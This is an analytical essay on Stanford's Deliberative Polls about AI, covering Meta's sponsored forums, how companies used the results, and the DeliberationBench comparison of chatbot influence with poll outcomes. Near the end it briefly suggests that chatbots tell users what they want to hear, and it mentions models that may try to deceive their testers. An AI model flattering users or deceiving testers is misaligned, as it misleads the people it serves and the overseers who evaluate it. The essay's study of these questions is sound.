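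The lab replies that unchanged opinions count as considered judgments too. Chang and colleagues add that some participants became more confident in their original views. This is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. The share of Americans with no opinion on whether an entertaining chatbot should stick to its role fell from 24 to 13 percent, so at least some people made up their minds. But the reply holds only if participants weighed the other side, and an unchanged average doesn't show whether they did. They had only about ten minutes of group discussion per question.

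The reply also makes it hard to show that the method has failed, because changed opinions count as improved and unchanged ones count as confirmed. Fishkin's case would be stronger if the lab said in advance what would count as failure, such as opinions shifting toward whichever side the briefing presents more persuasively.

An ordinary survey would have given a company much the same average answer on most of the American questions, at lower cost. But the company could not have known that without running the deliberation, and with only a survey it would have underestimated the objection to secret use of past conversations.

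### Why did participants warm to AI?

Participants generally left the forums with a better opinion of AI. In 2023 the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain. The lab has published this figure for eleven national samples across three forums, and it rose in all of them. The smallest rise was 1 point, in South Africa, and the largest was 12 points, in Turkey. Siu said in a Stanford CDDRL announcement that the 2023 shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion".

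The published figures don't establish that. Chang and colleagues left this question out of their comparison with the control group, and the reports on AI glasses include no such comparison for any question. Some control participants may have become more favorable to AI too.

Part of the rise could also come from people who had previously answered "don't know". In the American report on AI glasses, support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose by 7 points, but opposition hardly changed and the average rating didn't move significantly. Most of the rise in support was matched by a fall in "don't know" answers. The lab reports answers to the question about AI's positive impact as a percentage, so the same thing may have happened there.

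The setting may also have affected participants' views of AI. Software moderated the discussions, and participants in the 2025 forums on AI glasses could also ask questions of a chatbot that the lab had loaded with the briefing materials. In India 85 percent used it, as did 57 percent in the United States. Participants in both countries rated the event highly. People who have just enjoyed a weekend with a helpful AI system have some reason to think better of AI, apart from the arguments about it.

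Twenty percent of American participants and 51 percent of Indian participants agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". They may have been thinking of its prompts to discuss neglected arguments, which are meant to make the discussion more balanced. Even so, the lab should find out why half of the Indian participants had this impression.

If learning caused the warming, participants should have learned a fair amount, but they picked up the vocabulary better than they learned how the technology works. The share of American participants who could define an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model generates, rose from 34 to 50 percent in 2023 and from 38 to 55 percent in the 2025 forum on AI glasses. But only 13 percent of the American participants in 2025 could say what kind of data language models use, barely more than before the forum. In India,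 just 33 percent chose the right description of AI wearables after a weekend discussing them, slightly fewer than at the start.

Participants seem to have become more positive about AI in general but more demanding about particular uses of it. In 2023 the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 percent, and participants in all four countries became more opposed to the secret use of their conversations. Promotional briefings would be unlikely to have these effects.

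American opinion of AI fell between the 2023 and 2025 forums, however. Before deliberating, 38 percent of the American participants in 2025 thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives, about 12 points fewer than in 2023. Deliberation raised that to 47 percent, still below where the 2023 sample had begun. The two forums had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but a company that relied on the 2023 result two years later would have overestimated how favourably Americans viewed AI.

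The Norwegian experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues provides better evidence of a causal effect, because it used a control group to study support for AI itself. Support rose among participants who had learned about the proposed uses. The researchers present this as experimental backing for earlier observational studies, in which people who knew more about AI tended to support it more.

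The experiment makes it much more plausible that deliberating about AI can increase support for it. It is less clear that knowledge caused the increase, because the experiment compared people who deliberated with people who did not, and the deliberators got the facts together with the discussion, the experts and the experience of being consulted. To separate these, a future poll could give some people only the briefing and others briefings with the same facts but a different emphasis. If support rose by a similar amount in every group, learning would be the best explanation. Surveying everyone again a few months later would also help, since good feeling from a pleasant event should fade faster than an opinion based on reasons.

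## Who chooses the questions and who must act on the answers

Participants in a Deliberative Poll rate proposals that other people wrote beforehand, so they can weigh the arguments carefully and still reach a conclusion the organizers chose. Meta has a large say in the subject of the forums it sponsors. It looks for significant topics that involve hard trade-offs and affect a whole category of decisions. In 2023 it also chose the four countries.

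### What a fair discussion can miss

One of the 2023 questions, which *DeliberationBench* reprints, shows how a question's wording can limit what participants can express. Participants placed themselves on a scale about using chatbots to help with human relationships. The scale ran from allowing this even if the other person didn't know to allowing it only if the other person knew. Because both ends allow the practice, someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of people's relationships altogether has no natural place on the scale, and Meta would learn only what that person thinks about disclosure.

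A balanced briefing doesn't solve this, because it would give good arguments for both ends of the same scale. The problem falls under Fishkin's own criterion of meaningful choice. It also affects whole forums, since most questions in the company-sponsored polls concern how a product should behave after someone has decided to build it. The 2025 forum on AI glasses was a partial exception because it asked who should make the rules.

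The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has several safeguards against bias. It says outside reviewers checked the briefing for the Industry-Wide Forum for balance and accuracy. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American advocacy group), the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some also answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project wasn't entirely an outsider, though, since the lab had earlier named it as an adviser to the group of companies.

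Experts who disagree with one another can point out an option that the briefing left out. Participants still can't vote for it in the final survey, but Meta receives the main themes of the small-group discussions along with the survey results, so the company may learn of the objection without learning how many participants support the option. Stanford publishes the final report, which makes it hard for a sponsor to hide an embarrassing answer, but publication doesn't help if the embarrassing question was never asked.

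If a sponsor is comfortable with every option on the list, it has no need to rig the discussion. A better protection would be to have a separate random sample suggest proposals first, and to let the advisory committee make the final decision about which ones go into the survey.

### What the companies promised and what they changed

Meta's promises about using the chatbot forum's results have been so loose that it is hard to see how Meta could have broken them. *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta's announcement of the forum, said that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems" and that the company would publish the findings. Meta did publish them, but it made no firmer commitment to use them. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, writing as Meta's governance director,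 said that teams were reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work.

The commitments became somewhat more concrete after the 2024 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and would support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. The lab also said it would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded.

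The fullest account of what changed is Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026. It credits the forum with three effects:

- The results guided features that tell users about generative AI activity, such as notifications.
- They informed the company's strategy on what chatbots remember about users.
- They helped a team of design and product experts choose a "more neutral user experience" as the starting point for AI agents.

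Meta's most specific claim is about a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, its name for its shared virtual spaces. *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes the forum as ambitious and nearly global. Meta says the forum played "a direct role" in its giving people who build public virtual worlds the option to use mute assist, an automatic speech detection tool.

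All these claims come from Meta, and they don't show what the company would have done without a forum. It had other reasons to make the same changes. European law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful and harder to leave. The account is also vague in places, as "more neutral" could describe many designs.

Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. The proposal that large majorities supported in 2023 also required that users be able to delete those conversations. Meta acknowledges elsewhere in its account that participants wanted user controls, but a product team that read only the sentence about consensus could think the public had approved the use of past conversations without the option to delete them.

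Most participants in the 2023 deliberation wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. In August 2025, well over a year after those results came out, journalists revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after the journalists asked about them. Press exposure seems to have quickly brought about a change that the published results had not.

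Meta lists what participants in the Industry-Wide Forum thought but names no product or policy that changed as a result. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement quotes executives from only two of the six companies, Meta and Cohere. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", meaning security, privacy and safeguards. When the public endorses a company's existing priorities, the company doesn't yet have to give anything up. The lab plans to turn this work into guidelines and industry-wide recommendations, which would at least give outsiders something to check products against.

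Meta's *Governance Innovation* describes the forums as placing "more control in the hands of users". That is too strong, because users gain no power to make Meta do anything. The same document discusses the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta agreed in advance to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, so it evidently can bind itself. For forums, it could make the more modest promise to say before each poll which decision the poll will inform, and to answer each majority recommendation in writing afterwards.

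### Polls that fed into a decision

Fishkin's best examples of influence come from outside AI, and in each of them somebody had taken on an obligation before the participants met.

In Texas, regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers about where future power should come from. Eight companies did so with Deliberative Polls between 1996 and 1998. Across the polls, the share of customers willing to pay more for wind power rose from 52 to 84 percent. The companies added wind to their plans, and in 1999 the legislature set a statewide target for renewable energy. Texas later became the leading wind power state. It also has strong winds and plenty of open land, and federal tax credits made wind farms cheaper, so the polls don't fully explain its lead. But the companies did learn from them whether customers would accept a higher bill, a practical question they had to settle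 anyway.

South Korean President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against nuclear power, and in 2017 his government suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It promised to accept the judgment of a citizens' panel that used an adapted version of Fishkin's method. After about a month of study and a final three-day meeting, 59.5 percent of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction. This is stronger evidence of influence than the Texas case because the government followed a recommendation it didn't want. A majority of participants also favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power over time, which was much closer to the government's position.

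Mongolia went furthest in making deliberation a legal requirement. Since 2017, its parliament has had to hold a Deliberative Poll before amending the constitution. At the first one, participants turned against adding a second chamber of parliament after discussing it, and the amendments that legislators passed in 2019 did not include one. But legislators still cast the votes, and they may have had their own reasons to reject a second chamber, which would have been a rival to them.

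Each of these cases involved a specific decision and an institution responsible for making it, which the AI forums mostly lack. One of the Industry-Wide Forum's guiding questions is "How should AI agents be used?", but nobody at PayPal or Microsoft has to decide that by a given date. Each of the six companies can agree with the participants in general and wait for the others to act first.

Colorado's situation was closer to that of Texas, since legislators had a specific AI law to keep, amend or repeal. They passed it in 2024. In August 2025, two months before the lab's poll, they postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to revise it. The poll was therefore well timed. But Colorado has no statute like Mongolia's, and its legislators had no duty to consult the participants or to explain any disagreement with them.

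### Sponsored publics and organized publics

Because the forums are only weakly linked to decisions, some critics ask what the companies want from deliberation. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) compared why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned such projects, how they designed them and what resulted. Purpose matters because a company can benefit from a forum without following its conclusions. It gets news coverage and can tell regulators that it has consulted the public. It can also cite the participants if they agree with its plans, or say that it is still reviewing the findings if they don't.

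Public sponsors can do this too. Critics of the European Union's citizen deliberations on digital policy argue that the deliberations helped build support for policies that technology companies had already lobbied to shape. Agreement between citizens and policymakers becomes suspicious when the organizations with the most to gain have influenced the options that citizens discuss.

A deeper objection, which applies even to a poll with a perfect agenda and no corporate money, is that democracy depends more on organized groups than on samples of individuals. On this view, people usually form their political opinions in unions, churches, parties and campaigns rather than alone. There they learn what they have in common with other members and what they would give up to keep the group together. Because these groups last, they can bargain with the powerful, remember a broken promise and come back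 the following year, while the participants in a Deliberative Poll go home at the end of the weekend.

The long dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States is a good illustration because it centred on an algorithm. The weight the algorithm gave to age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families insisted on taking part. These groups wanted different things and had to keep dealing with one another. They took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept, though without much enthusiasm. A random sample of the public might have produced a sensible answer in a weekend, but it could not have made the transplant system adopt it.

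This objection seems right about power. The 1,545 former participants have no organization and mostly don't know one another, so nobody at Meta has to fear what they will do, whereas a consumer group or a union of content moderators can sue, strike or lobby.

Fishkin's side has a good reply about inclusion, which is that a random sample brings in people whom no group represents, including some who would never attend a campaign meeting. Organized groups speak for people who are organized, and rational ignorance gives most people little reason to join a group about chatbot memory or AI glasses. AI companies are likely to be the best organized participants in any contest over AI policy. The kidney case also took ten years, a very long time in AI.

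The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* treats deliberation as a complement to representative government, and Fishkin resists replacing elections with samples of the public. A privacy group could press Meta for a delete button and use the 2023 results to show that ordinary people agreed with it after hearing the other side. The poll would then give evidence to people who have power of their own. This also suggests Siu is right that voluntary experiments aren't enough. But the incentives she proposes for companies to consult would produce more forums and wouldn't by themselves make anyone respond to them.

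### Catastrophic risk and the speed of AI

The lab's polls have covered a narrow part of AI policy, mainly product behaviour and consumer protection. None centred on catastrophic risk, a pause in training or oversight of the most capable "frontier" models. The polls therefore provide no direct evidence of what an informed public would want done about the dangers that most worry many AI researchers.

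In February 2025 the lab and Missions Publiques, a French organization that runs citizen consultations, launched a coalition that aims to have more than 10,000 people around the world deliberate about AI governance. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests putting broader questions to the public, using AI models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it.

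Whether deliberation could handle frontier AI depends on the task. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four:

| Task | Suitable for a citizens' assembly? |
|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes |
| Working out the technical cause of an incident | No, because it needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy |
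| Choosing an emergency response | Only by setting limits in advance on what officials may do |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes |

The argument is about assemblies, but it also applies fairly well to Deliberative Polls. A representative sample could say whether it would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower chance of disaster, but it would be much worse at judging whether a particular model had tried to deceive its testers. Most American participants in the forum on AI glasses still couldn't identify the kind of data that language models learn from.

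Values questions are harder to separate from technical ones than the table suggests. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how large it is and what people would gain by taking it, and experts disagree widely about both. Participants would probably reach different conclusions if their briefing put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten rather than one in a thousand. Organizers could present both estimates and the reasons for them, or ask participants what they would want in each case. Whoever chose the range of estimates would still have a good deal of influence over the answer.

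The process is also slow. Meta announced the chatbot forum in June 2023, held it in October and released the findings the following April. Meta replies that it deliberately asked about basic values so that it could return to the results as products changed. This is a reasonable way to apply a slow process to a fast-changing technology, and it fits the first row of the table. It works less well if people's values shift, and the American participants in 2025 began with a noticeably worse opinion of AI than those in 2023.

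A public verdict on frontier AI would also have to bind competitors. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will cooperate. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The players need to see that the others are cooperating, and they need a witness whom everyone believes, but they don't need a world government to force them to cooperate.

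Outside inspectors could do the checking, but the essay argues that they won't reassure a rival if the labs bring them in and define the risk thresholds they use. It proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. This would address the sponsorship problem much more directly than Meta's forums do. It is less clear why Washington or Beijing would trust the assembly when its verdict hurt them. South Korea's president had promised to comply with that country's panel, and a global assembly would need the same promise from at least two leaders.

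### Deliberative Polls as a yardstick for chatbots

The lab's results also have a use that doesn't depend on decision-makers acting on them. *DeliberationBench* uses them to judge how language models influence people's opinions. This influence is hard to judge because a chatbot may change a user's mind by explaining something or by manipulating them, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about which changes are improvements. *DeliberationBench* therefore tests whether a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll does.

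The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for opinions on proposals from one of 12 topics. Three quarters then discussed the topic with one of six language models, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. Everyone then gave their opinions on the proposals again. The researchers compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in the Deliberative Poll that had originally used it.

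The two sets of changes were positively correlated. Where deliberation had made people more favourable to a proposal, talking to a chatbot about it tended to do the same. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls, barely changed after the chatbot conversations. One possible reason is that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, and strangers with opposing views are less inclined to do so.

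The benchmark rests on the assumption that a Deliberative Poll is a legitimate way to change people's minds, and that influence in the same direction is therefore probably better than influence in another. The researchers concede that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing and can't do so neutrally. They also accept that polls go out of date, and that a chatbot could sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a relevant fact the participants never heard.

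The agenda problem arises here too, because Meta helped to choose the subject of a test that researchers later applied to its own product. Of the 65 proposals, 34 come from the chatbot forum that Meta sponsored, and one of the six models was Meta's Llama 4 Scout. There is no sign that this favoured Meta's model, but it is a poor arrangement for a supposedly independent standard. The AI proposals also provide a rather weak standard, since few of the American averages in that forum moved significantly more or less than the control group's. The researchers advise against training models to match the benchmark. A model could learn to push opinion in the same direction as a poll without giving people better reasons for their views.
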